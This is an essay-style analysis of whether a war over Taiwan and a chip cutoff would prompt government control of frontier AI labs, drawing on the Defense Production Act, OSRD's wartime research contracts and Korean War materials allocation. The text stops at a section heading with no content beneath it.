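# War over Taiwan and wartime government control of AI development

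## The forecast and the terms it uses

Wartime control of artificial intelligence means that a government, citing war or emergency, decides how AI developers, the owners of their computing capacity or the makers of their chips operate. It can be as mild as a military contract that takes priority over other orders, or as severe as a government agency taking over a data center and running it. Governments gave orders of this kind to other industries in the wars of the twentieth century, and sometimes took over their plants. The question of whether they would do the same to AI comes up mostly over Taiwan, because China claims the island as its own territory and one company there makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

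In its strongest form, the forecast is that governments, including that of the United States, will take emergency control of advanced AI within months if China moves against Taiwan, the world loses Taiwan's chips for some other reason, or great powers go to war elsewhere. Officials will decide which companies train the most capable models, on whose chips and for what purpose, and they will keep much of that power after the fighting stops. Because the forecast is about the cause as well as the outcome, a peacetime takeover of AI companies by a government that fears the technology would not support it.

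Few writers have made the whole forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, came close in a long 2024 essay. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led project for artificial general intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project, and that Washington would commit fully to it. But he expected the race with China to drive this, with war as a possible backdrop. Some people arguing about AI online make a blunter prediction that a United States at war, with no new chips coming in, would take processors from companies that were wasting them and give them to companies or government laboratories with a military use for them. This is very nearly the forecast, but they assert it without saying which powers the government would use.

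More careful writers tend to defend only one half of the forecast, either the part about chips and Taiwan or the part about state control. On the first, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives AI chips the strategic importance that uranium had in the nuclear age, and recommends building chip factories at home to reduce the danger in Taiwan. It also says that several corporate-funded "AI Manhattan Projects" already exist. A 2026 paper in Domino Theory, an online magazine about Taiwan, describes the AI race and the tension over the island as a loop, in which each side's attempt to secure chips looks like an attack to the other. On state control, the blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, reads a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic as the start of a longer struggle over how far the US government can coerce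 such companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a war, arguing that the gap between company rules and state rules shrinks once companies themselves class their best models as high-risk. The full forecast needs both halves, and its argument is weakest in the step from a loss of chips to an order from the state.

### Labs, compute and one company in Taiwan

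A frontier developer, usually called a lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American labs that come up most are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese labs. A lab trains a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Compute means the AI chips and data centers that labs use to train models and run them for users. The chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), along with some more specialized designs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that "there is no frontier AI without frontier compute." Compute is also concentrated. According to a forecast in Domino Theory, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft will each have at least a million AI chips, so a government that wanted to control American compute would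 have to deal with only a few companies.

Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in its factories, called fabs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said, "No TSMC, no Nvidia." Making the chips takes hundreds of precise steps in clean rooms. TSMC, which makes only chips that other companies design, has been able to spread the cost of mastering those steps over a large part of the industry's orders. Rivals lag for different reasons. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, struggles to get consistently good chips out of its most advanced production lines, partly because the Dutch authorities, under American pressure, have largely blocked exports of the lithography machines it would need. TSMC is building fabs in the United States and Europe, which should reduce the dependence on Taiwan over time. But the chips also have to go somewhere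 for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory dies into a finished AI chip.

A chip cutoff is the loss of Taiwan's chip exports from any cause, and China could bring one about in more than one way. In a quarantine, its coast guard and customs officers would take control of shipping to Taiwan and present this as law enforcement rather than war. Finished chips might still leave by air for as long as Beijing allowed it. In a blockade, China's military would close the island's sea and air traffic, stopping chip exports as well as the fuel and materials that the fabs need. In an invasion, it would land troops to take the island, putting the fabs and their engineers in the line of fire. China could also make smaller moves. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* examines the seizure of one of Taiwan's outlying islands and points out that Beijing would lose surprise and rouse opposition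 in Taiwan and abroad.

### A ladder of control

The main American law in this argument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three remaining titles. Title I lets the president put defense orders first and allocate scarce goods. Title III lets him finance production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and some separate powers, including power over voluntary agreements, which are government-approved plans that let competitors cooperate with protection from antitrust law.

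"Control" could mean almost anything from sending AI companies a questionnaire to taking them over, so it helps to rank the possibilities from mildest to most severe.

1. *Information demands.* The government makes a company report what it is building. President Biden did this in October 2023, when his Executive Order 14110 invoked the DPA to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Critics thought it an abuse of the statute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) sets out their case: Congress wrote the DPA to secure the supply of critical materials for defense, which is a long way from supervising software.

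2. *Priority contracts.* A rated order is a government order that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other customers under Title I. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave $200 million contracts to each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the companies signed them freely. Were the Pentagon to put a priority rating on such a contract, the lab would have to serve the military first whenever its data centers were full, and its paying users would wait.

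3. *Allocation of compute.* Allocation is a government decision on who may receive or use a scarce good, and how much. After a chip cutoff, officials might tell cloud companies which labs could rent their processors and for how many hours. To control a market in this way the president must find that the good is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption to civilian buyers. The nearest thing in peacetime is a bill called the GAIN Act, which Defense One (2025) described as a requirement on chipmakers to offer their chips to American companies before selling them to China. That bill ranks Americans ahead of foreigners. Wartime allocation would have to rank Americans against each other, which is politically a much nastier job.

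4. *Directed research.* The government decides what a lab works on. Contract mobilization is the gentle way: officials direct private research through government contracts while the organizations stay private. There is also a way that involves threats. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, makes the legal answer depend on what exactly the government demands. The same goes for its place on the ladder. An order for the model that Anthropic already sells would be a priority contract, however rude. An order to train a different model, without the company's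 limits, would be directed research.

5. *Seizure.* The government takes possession of a plant or company and runs it. In AI this might mean federal officials in charge of Colossus 2, xAI's giant data center, with xAI's engineers working for them or gone. Washington has not done this to any lab.

The title of the 1950 Defense Production Act (DPA) that covered requisition of property lapsed in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize a lab would need a different statute. People still often talk as if the DPA were mainly a tool for seizure. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, traces some of that impression to the COVID-19 pandemic, when mention of the law strengthened the belief that it was a way to "nationalize" industry.

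### Five links

The forecast is a chain of five claims: a trigger, a supply loss, a political demand, a legal instrument and persistence. Separating them shows how the whole forecast can be unlikely even if each step sounds likely. For illustration, if each claim had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 33 percent of the time. At 60 percent each, the figure falls to 8 percent. Someone asking only what would happen once a war had begun can leave out the trigger, which raises the result in the 80 percent case to 41 percent.

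The **trigger** is an act by China or another great power that leaders elsewhere treat as an emergency. An invasion would qualify immediately, but a quarantine might not, because it is designed to leave other governments arguing about what to call it. Writers disagree about whether Taiwan's chip industry makes a Chinese attack more or less likely. The old idea of a "silicon shield" held that China would not risk wrecking factories it also depended on. Lawfare, an outlet on national security law, has suggested that the shield may be weakening because American export controls are cutting China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so China would lose less if the factories were destroyed. The trigger could also be a conflict over AI itself that doesn't involve Taiwan. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states could sabotage a rival's AI projects, even with physical strikes on data centers,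 to stop the rival from gaining a monopoly on power.

**Supply loss.** Taiwan's exports have to stop for long enough that stockpiles and fabs elsewhere cannot fill the gap. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls it almost certain that a conflict would slow AI progress by disrupting access to compute. It cites damage estimates ranging from 20 months for other chipmakers to catch up with TSMC to about 15 years of crippled production. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so the first loss would be growth in computing capacity, and the shortage would worsen as demand rose and old chips failed. This is the one link the forecast could do without, because a government in a great-power war might want control of the labs even if chip supplies were uninterrupted.

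**Political demand** requires that leaders want advanced AI for the war they are fighting and believe that companies will not willingly supply enough of it. There is decent evidence that they want it. OpenAI's models already work inside a command-and-control platform from the arms maker Anduril, and Anthropic put its own on a platform that the software company Palantir runs for American military users. It is harder to establish that companies would be unwilling. Labs that want the contracts, or want to be seen helping, give officials little reason to impose stronger controls. Other emergencies would also compete for leaders' attention. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, a witness at the hearing that Defense One covered, expected a Chinese takeover of Taiwan to cause a global depression, and a cabinet facing one may put food and fuel ahead of AI.

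The **legal instrument** must be a law that gives the government the power in question, covers AI models and computing services as well as steel and vaccines, and is in force on the day. The last condition may not be met, because most of the DPA has a sunset clause, meaning it expires on a set date unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has been renewing it a few months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the expiration date moved from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap, changed that date to December 11, and President Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

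Under current law, the president can use Title I without a war, as long as he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A war over Taiwan would easily meet that requirement, but the threat to Anthropic might not have, because it came without such a declaration.

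**Persistence** means that control has to outlast the emergency. According to the ratchet effect thesis, government power grows in a crisis and afterwards falls back only part of the way. The Defense Production Act (DPA) offers evidence for and against this. Congress included a sunset clause from the start but has kept renewing the act more than seventy years after the Korean War, which looks like a ratchet. However, the act no longer includes the power to requisition property, which was its closest power to seizure.

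Oil went through a smaller version of the same sequence in 2026, with a war, a supply loss, a political demand and a legal instrument all within eight months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, the war limited energy shipments around the world, and crude and diesel prices surged ahead of the November elections. On October 22, Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defense and invoked the DPA, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reported. The part of the law he invoked lets him offer financial incentives to producers, which is below the lowest rung of the ladder because no company has to take the money.

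## 1940–1947: mobilizing science by contract

The United States organized its scientists for the Second World War mostly by paying them. Before the war, the federal government funded little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture, and by 1940 several leading scientists feared that the armed services had fallen far behind in weapons. As France collapsed, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took their case to President Franklin Roosevelt, with support from the presidents of MIT and Harvard and from Frank Jewett, the head of Bell Labs. Roosevelt met him on June 12, 1940, and on June 27 created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman.

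The committee had eight members and no other staff, and its money came from the president's discretionary budget. At its first meeting, on July 2, it decided to pay universities and companies to do the research instead of doing it itself. Gross and Sampat (2022) describe this as a radical step at the time in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, the economic history that most of the figures below come from. The United States did not enter the war for another seventeen months. A war between other countries was enough to start the mobilization, so a forecast about Taiwan does not have to assume an attack on American forces.

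The NDRC could pay for research but not for the development work that turns a prototype into equipment, and it had no medical program. On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt put the NDRC inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Bush directed OSRD, which received money from Congress and included a new Committee on Medical Research. At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time paid employees.

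### From a military problem to a contract

An idea for a project could come from an officer, a scientist inside OSRD or an Allied government. Civilian scientists in the section that handled the subject turned it into a short proposal covering the plan of work, possible contractors, cost and time. The NDRC voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot.

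The military could still turn down technology it had requested. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter 2016) describes an Army Air Forces request for a way to land planes without revealing the base's location to the enemy. The NDRC came up with ultraviolet beacons for the runway and lamps for the aircraft, and a test plane landed with them in August 1942. The Army Air Forces then advised against using the system because they didn't think night flying needed more secrecy.

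In medical research, laboratories proposed the projects themselves. More than thirty committees of outside experts graded the proposals, and OSRD usually funded those with good grades.

To find contractors, the NDRC surveyed universities' staff, facilities and current research in the summer of 1940. People at the agency called the resulting list "the Bible." They cared much more about speed and quality than about cost or spreading the money widely, so they favored institutions that already had the people and equipment. The NDRC's leaders chose this approach even though they expected criticism for it.

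Under an OSRD contract, a contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but chose its own method. Contracts were short, often six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, and contractors usually started work on the basis of that letter, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The OSRD division chief then followed the work, and a military liaison officer kept the scientists in touch with the service that wanted the device.

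Civilians, not generals, ran OSRD. In his 1968 foreword to the official history, Baxter's *Scientists Against Time*, Bush called the agency's independence from military control its essential element and added that the president did not interfere either. He was praising his own agency, and Gross and Sampat warn that the people who wrote OSRD's early histories had policy agendas. But civilians held the budget and chose the contractors, which supports his claim about military control.

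### Money, patents, secrecy and the draft

OSRD covered the cost of research and added an allowance for overhead, meaning buildings and administration. The allowance was 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms. Paying overhead was new and made it easier for employers to lend out their best people.

Patents caused more trouble because the NDRC's first contracts let the committee alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. The contracts asked them to lend their best staff, at cost, for work in fields where they had already spent years and their own money. The government might then license the resulting invention to a competitor and refuse them a license.

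After long negotiations, the NDRC conceded a "long form" clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government an irrevocable, royalty-free license to make and use it for military and national defense purposes. The NDRC had wanted the license to cover every government use. It kept the original "short form" clause, which favored government ownership, for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. The big university laboratories for radar, rockets and submarine detection worked under the short form, as did medical researchers.

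OSRD's security rules let its divisions share only the information that the work required. Employees of its contractors could still be drafted, though OSRD had an office to help them with deferments. In September 1943 the draft authorities sent local boards a memorandum on a list of 149 critical occupations, which Kline (1943), the secretary of the American Mathematical Society, passed on to the society's members. Rebecca Stone writes in *Student Draft Deferment and US Higher Education* that neither working scientists nor science students had been exempt from service.

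The scientists also stayed on their employers' payrolls, which sometimes hurt their families. In June 1942 two Navy blimps collided off New Jersey during an OSRD test of underwater flares, killing twelve men, five of them scientists. Because universities paid the scientists, federal injury compensation did not cover their families. Congress had to pass an act, which Roosevelt signed in March 1944, to compensate four of the families.

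OSRD spent $6.2 million in its first budget year, 1940–41, and $142.5 million two years later. In total it spent more than $536 million, over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, through more than 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat compiled the contracts from OSRD's records in the National Archives and found the money highly concentrated. MIT received 23.1 percent of it, the California Institute of Technology 16.6 percent, and the ten largest university contractors 61.5 percent. The ten largest corporate contractors received 12.5 percent, led by Western Electric with 3.3 percent, so there is less evidence on how the system treated big companies than the totals suggest.

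### The Radiation Laboratory

Radar, which finds ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, was OSRD's largest program. Physicists understood the principle well before the war, but equipment for the very high frequencies the military needed was still too primitive. In the fall of 1940 a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought American scientists the missing part, the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves.

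The NDRC put a new laboratory at MIT, which had a handful of scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to the ocean and an airport for tests. It named the site the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Research began on November 10, 1940, with about twenty scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester. The National Archives' *Records of the office of Scientific Research and Development* dates the contract to February 5, 1941, so the laboratory had worked for twelve weeks without one. By then its staff had tested radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes.

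The scientists expected to hand a working model to a manufacturer and start on the next. This failed because the few companies that knew how to make radar parts were busy with other war orders. Companies instead sent engineers to MIT to learn the device and prepare drawings. The laboratory and the company then tested prototypes together before the company set up a production line. Laboratory staff followed the equipment to military bases and to the front, where they trained operators and worked out tactics. Elsewhere in OSRD, soldiers who tested new devices without a scientist present often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions.

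The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people. The NDRC rejected a proposal to divide it among several universities because it expected a split to hurt efficiency and make security harder. It did move the work on jamming enemy radar to Harvard under a separate contract, and the staff there reached about 800.

By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar. MIT received $106.8 million from OSRD, 94 percent of it for the Radiation Laboratory, so the research there cost about one-thirtieth as much as the equipment. OSRD could give scientists a free hand partly because research cost so much less than equipment, which the services paid for themselves.

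### Why atomic research went to the Army

Atomic research began on similar terms. Roosevelt had set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged him to, and the NDRC absorbed it the next year. The NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether the work had any military value, and early spending was only a few hundred thousand dollars. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be feasible, though he had only laboratory data, and Roosevelt told him to proceed. By May 1942 OSRD was funding five methods of making the material for a bomb, and none was clearly ahead.

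The bomb project moved from civilian to Army control because its leaders decided to build plants before they knew which method worked. The military believed that Germany was probably pursuing a bomb as well, and the scientists in charge wanted pilot plants for all five methods at once. Bush and Conant sent the proposal to Roosevelt and suggested that the Army build the plants. On December 2, 1942, the Chicago group produced the first controlled chain reaction, but its experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Most of the remaining work was huge construction and engineering, for one customer, in an industry that did not yet exist. Radar, which had many uses and companies that could learn to make it, stayed under civilian control.

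The Army Corps of Engineers took over OSRD's atomic contracts in the spring of 1943 and put them into the Manhattan Project under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. The National Archives dates the handover to March 31, while Gross and Sampat date it to May 1. By then, OSRD had written more than 100 atomic contracts, worth $19 million, with nearly 50 contractors. Groves turned the research groups toward production and brought in industrial companies to run the sites.

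The Army took over the university laboratories' contracts rather than seizing the laboratories, and Bush and Conant stayed on as advisers. OSRD's early atomic contracts had used the long form clause, which left ownership of inventions to the contractors. But once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure ownership for the government, and every contractor agreed to switch retroactively to the short form. The Patent Office also put secrecy orders on most of the nuclear patent applications.

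This is the most revealing episode in OSRD's history for the AI forecast. Officials had been content with a license, but when the research seemed likely to produce a decisive weapon, they wanted ownership, including of work already done. Contractors agreed, though they probably could not have refused for long in 1942.

### Companies with their own money

Drug companies resemble AI labs more than MIT does, because they had their own capital and markets. In late 1941 OSRD's medical committee brought together Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to persuade them to work on mass-producing penicillin, which nobody could yet do. The companies were reluctant, and OSRD offered them no money for production. It gave them evidence that the drug worked, passed technical information between them, and helped them get equipment through the War Production Board, the agency that directed wartime industry. It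 also negotiated waivers from antitrust scrutiny, similar to the protection that the Defense Production Act's voluntary agreements later offered. The companies invested for patriotic, reputational and competitive reasons. When the need grew, the board recruited 20 firms and supplied materials and some funding. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

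The same medical committee dealt with a wartime supply loss that resembles a chip cutoff. Quinine, the standard malaria treatment, came from tree bark, and Japan cut off nearly all of the American supply when it seized Java in 1942. OSRD was already looking for substitutes, and it went on to support tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Many companies took part without signing formal contracts, perhaps because they disliked the short form patent clause, and some shared their compounds only in confidence.

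The Army relied on atabrine, a drug that companies had sold before the war and that soldiers hated for its side effects. Researchers established that it was safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it. Chloroquine, the best new drug from the program, arrived too late for the war. OSRD did not take over any drug company in either program, and the shortage of malaria drugs eased mainly because the military made better use of a substitute it already had. AI developers would have a harder time if they were cut off from Taiwan's chips, because no adequate replacement is available.

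### How OSRD closed

The Radiation Laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, and its completed projects went to the Army and Navy. The medical committee ended in January 1947. President Truman's order of December 26, 1947, abolished OSRD at the end of that year and assigned the National Military Establishment, the new body over the armed services, to settle OSRD's affairs. The National Institutes of Health took over the medical work, and the services took over weapons research. Nuclear research went to the Atomic Energy Commission, under a government monopoly.

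*The Postwar Organization of Science*, a history of the National Academy of Sciences, describes the Academy as the contractor most concerned about OSRD's plans to demobilize, because the Academy's committees had been the foundation of the medical program. Bush wanted a single civilian agency to fund basic research in peacetime. Congress debated the idea for five years, and in the meantime the military and other agencies funded the research. Some of these agencies kept OSRD's overhead payments and patent terms.

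Research under OSRD contracts produced about 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat find that the wartime spending helped create technology clusters around the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. OSRD picked places that were already strong, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the money from their head start. Still, the result is consistent with federal policy, since the government stopped directing most of this research but kept paying for it.

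### A frontier lab under the same terms

In 1968 Bush warned that an organization that had worked once might not work again under new conditions, but parts of the OSRD model would still suit a frontier lab. Talent was scarce then too, and OSRD recruited it quickly. By October 1941, before Pearl Harbor, its research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists. A wartime government looking for people who can train advanced models would find many of them in a handful of companies and would have little need for a survey to locate them.

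The military is also already a customer, since the Pentagon has contracts with four of the labs. If radar is any guide, the labs would have to send staff with their models, because units would otherwise misuse the models or give up on them too early.

The parallel with today's AI labs is much weaker on money. At the conversion rate that Gross and Sampat use for OSRD as a whole, MIT's share comes to about $1.8 billion in 2022 dollars, roughly nine times the $200 million contract that each of the four labs signed in 2025. MIT also had no paying customers waiting for microwave research. A frontier lab raises its own capital and sells to users around the world, so if its data centers were full, every hour of computing it supplied to the Pentagon at cost would be an hour it could have sold at a profit. Companies in 1940 turned down contracts over patent rights alone. *Crisis Innovation Policy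 from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat 2021) lists the disruption of other innovation among the main trade-offs in crisis research, and a lab that dropped its civilian customers would be a serious case of it.

Ownership would be a problem too. OSRD tended to claim inventions when the government had supplied the equipment, but frontier labs own their computing capacity or rent it from other companies. By OSRD's reasoning, a lab would keep its inventions and give the military a license, as companies did under the long form. But a patent license lets someone else build a device, while an AI model is a file of numbers that needs a data center to run, so the military would want the file and the computing time. It would also want to decide how to use them, which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about in February 2026.

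A research contract would not produce more chips. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ranked its own projects by priority for scarce materials, but penicillin makers still needed the War Production Board to get equipment. OSRD never had allocation powers over private industry, so a modern version would need a second agency to divide up computing time after a chip cutoff.

Foreign staff would be another difficulty. OSRD worked closely with British scientists and benefited from émigrés such as Szilard. AI labs also recruit from many countries, but one of them is China, and a war over Taiwan would immediately put Chinese researchers under suspicion. A lab might have to move them off military projects or lose them altogether. Gross and Sampat point out that research ability is now spread much more widely around the world than it was in the 1940s, so a scientist shut out of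 an American lab would have far more places to go.

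## 1950–1953: Korean War mobilization and the law that stayed

The Office of Scientific Research and Development could pay for research but had no power to make a steel mill fill an order. Presidents had that power during the Second World War under the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, but much of it lapsed after 1945. When North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, President Harry Truman had to ask Congress to restore it. Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA), which he signed on September 8, about seven weeks after he asked.

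### Why a limited war led to a broad mobilization

American leaders wanted to confine the fighting to Korea. Blakemore's history of the act describes their fear that Communist forces would open a second front that the United States had no troops left to meet. Even so, Truman moved slowly at first. According to *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's history for the Army War College, he began by trying to hold down wages and prices and left industrial planning to a weak advisory board, while shoppers hoarded food.

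After China entered the war in late November, Truman used the act in full. In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the National Emergency* (1950), broadcast on December 15, he blamed the Soviet Union and said that Europe was also in great danger. The armed forces had grown from under 1.5 million people in June to about 2.5 million, and he wanted nearly 3.5 million. He promised that within a year factories would turn out planes at five times the current rate and combat vehicles at four times. Congress raised defense appropriations from an average of less than $13 billion a year before the invasion to $48 billion for fiscal 1951 and $60 billion for fiscal 1952.

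The next day Truman proclaimed a national emergency. He chose an emergency over a declared state of war because he hoped to confine the conflict to Korea, according to DocsTeach's *Presidential Proclamation 2914*. The New York Times' *President Proclaims a National Emergency* (1950) reported that most of the powers the proclamation revived were nominal, apart from the right to take back airfields and plants built during the Second World War. Truman already had the critical powers under the DPA.

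In April 1952, when the peace treaty with Japan took effect, Truman ended the national emergencies declared in 1939 and 1941 but kept the Korean War emergency in force. Historydraft's *Korean War* dates the end of that emergency to September 14, 1978, twenty-five years after the armistice.

Truman did not take his strongest measures until five months after the fighting began, amid fear of a wider war, so the US government might respond to a quarantine of Taiwan with only hesitant steps until something worse happened. The Korean War shortages came mostly from the government's own orders, since no enemy had cut off American steel. Rearmament could make AI chips scarce in the same way, even if Taiwan kept shipping them.

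### Seven titles and nineteen agencies

The original act had seven titles and covered far more than arms factories. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a report for Congress, gives the dates when four of the titles ended.

| Title | Power in 1950 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials | Survived |
| II | Requisition equipment, supplies and other property | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
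| III | Expand production with loans and purchases | Survived |
| IV | Control wages and prices | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settle labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, voluntary agreements, a reserve of executives for government service | Survived |

To run the mobilization, Truman created the Office of Defense Mobilization on the day he proclaimed the emergency. Charles E. Wilson resigned as president of General Electric to direct it, and he oversaw nineteen agencies. The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, issued most of the orders about materials, and other agencies handled prices and wages. In August 1951, *Executive Order 10281* (Truman, 1951) created another agency to buy scarce materials, also under Wilson's direction.

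Wilson tried to add arms production without replacing civilian production. Defense planners wanted to build new arms plants rather than convert factories that made cars, refrigerators and televisions. Wilson told the public that industry would still build more cars in 1951 than it had in 1948. During the Second World War, by contrast, the government had banned nonessential production.

### Allocating steel, copper and aluminum

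The first controls on metals were simple cuts. Time magazine reported that the National Production Authority had ordered civilian users to take 15 percent less copper in January and February 1951 and 20 percent less in March. It cut civilian use of nickel by 35 percent for the whole quarter.

Officials also gave defense orders priority ratings, but these only determined which orders mills filled first. If rated orders call for more metal than the mills can make, some will go unfilled, and nobody knows in advance which ones. *Red gold* (Dorn, 2024), a study of copper during the war, finds that the early, looser controls quickly proved inadequate and left planners almost no choice but to adopt a stricter system, the Controlled Materials Plan.

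The plan dated from the Second World War. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, and only in certain forms and shapes. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so officials could regulate thousands of products by controlling a few materials. They allotted the metals one quarter at a time, roughly as follows (the numbers in this example are invented).

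1. *Estimate supply.* The mills expect to deliver 100,000 tons of copper next quarter.

2. *Collect requests.* The Defense Department asks for 50,000 tons, the Atomic Energy Commission for 10,000, and the officials responsible for civilian industry for 70,000. That is 130,000 tons, or 30,000 too many.

3. *Cut the requests to fit.* The planners allot 45,000 tons to the Defense Department, 10,000 to the Atomic Energy Commission and 45,000 to civilian industry. The total is now exactly 100,000.

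4. *Match the metals.* The Defense Department has ordered 400 generators. The manufacturer's bill of materials, a list of everything that goes into the product, calls for 2 tons of steel, half a ton of copper and a tenth of a ton of aluminum for each one. The whole order therefore needs 800 tons of steel, 200 of copper and 40 of aluminum. If the department can spare only 150 tons of copper, the company can build 300 generators, which need 600 tons of steel and 30 of aluminum. The other 200 tons of steel and 10 tons of aluminum would sit idle in its warehouse, so the department gives them to someone else.

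5. *Pass the allotment down.* The generator company buys its copper windings from a subcontractor and transfers 100 tons of its copper allotment to that firm. Both companies then order from the mills, which put orders with an allotment ahead of all others.

The planners never allotted more metal than they expected the mills to make, so an allotment, unlike a priority rating, made a company fairly sure of getting its metal.

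The rules also covered late deliveries and hoarding. According to *Washington Orders* (1952), a notice in the trade magazine Plating, a company could charge a delayed copper shipment to the quarter in which the mill should have delivered it, so it did not lose part of its next allotment. Without permission, makers of "Class B" products, goods whose manufacturers got their allotments directly from the government, could not use copper from their own inventory on top of their allotment. A factory with an allotment of 100 tons and another 30 in its warehouse could therefore use only 100.

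The revived plan began on July 1, 1951. At first it rationed metal only for defense production, and Time reported that civilian manufacturers would have to scramble for whatever was left. They could not compete with defense suppliers for the remaining metal, so Wilson extended the plan to them, although officials had set out to disturb the civilian economy as little as possible.

Physics Today's *NPA priority aid for labs* reports that relying on emergency help from the National Production Authority for much of their metal had also delayed many of the laboratories' research projects. A new order, M-71, let laboratories certify their own purchases of small amounts, including up to 500 pounds of aluminum. Those that needed more had to apply for a special quota.

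A government could allocate compute in a similar way, though it would probably allot hours on existing chips, since chips, unlike copper, are not used up in one product. Step 4 would be the hard part. An engineer can list the metal in a generator, but nobody can say in advance how much computing time a research project will need or whether it will work. Officials would have to rely on the labs' estimates, and every lab would have a reason to ask for too much.

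### Paying for new capacity

Allocation divides up the existing supply. To increase that supply, the government used three kinds of financial help. Under Title III, it made or guaranteed loans and signed commitments to buy a plant's output. Tax law provided the third kind, a fast write-off that let a company deduct the cost of a certified defense plant from its taxable income over five years instead of over the plant's useful life.

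Suppose a company built a $50 million aluminum smelter with a useful life of twenty years. It would normally deduct $2.5 million a year. With the fast write-off, it deducted $10 million a year for five years and nothing after that. At a tax rate of 50 percent, it paid $3.75 million less tax in each of the first five years and $1.25 million more in each of the next fifteen. The total tax was the same, so the write-off worked like an interest-free loan from the Treasury.

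Bell counts more than 1,700 federally backed loans under Title III, worth over $4 billion, by the mid-1970s. In aluminum, the money helped Olin Industries, Harvey Machine and Wheland open three factories in Illinois, California and Tennessee. Planners expected the new plants to double the tonnage available in 1950. The government also bought aluminum, and in 1955 its DPA spending covered 16 percent of the country's production. Many executives complained that these purchases raised prices and took too much metal from civilian buyers. The program had lost more than $1.3 billion by 1965.

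American spending on new plants and equipment rose from $17.8 billion in 1950 to $24.1 billion in 1952, and steel output shortly after the armistice was 25 percent above its 1950 level. But for much of the war, the new capacity came too slowly. In the summer of 1951 the country had a 22-month backlog of orders for machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, partly because price ceilings discouraged manufacturers from making more. Officials postponed some production schedules into 1955. Military aircraft output in 1952 was about three times the 1950 rate, well short of the fivefold increase Truman had promised within a year.

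The Controlled Materials Plan could redirect copper from one quarter to the next, but a new smelter took years to build. A chip factory is much harder to build than a smelter, so emergency powers are unlikely to replace Taiwan's chips quickly.

### The steel seizure

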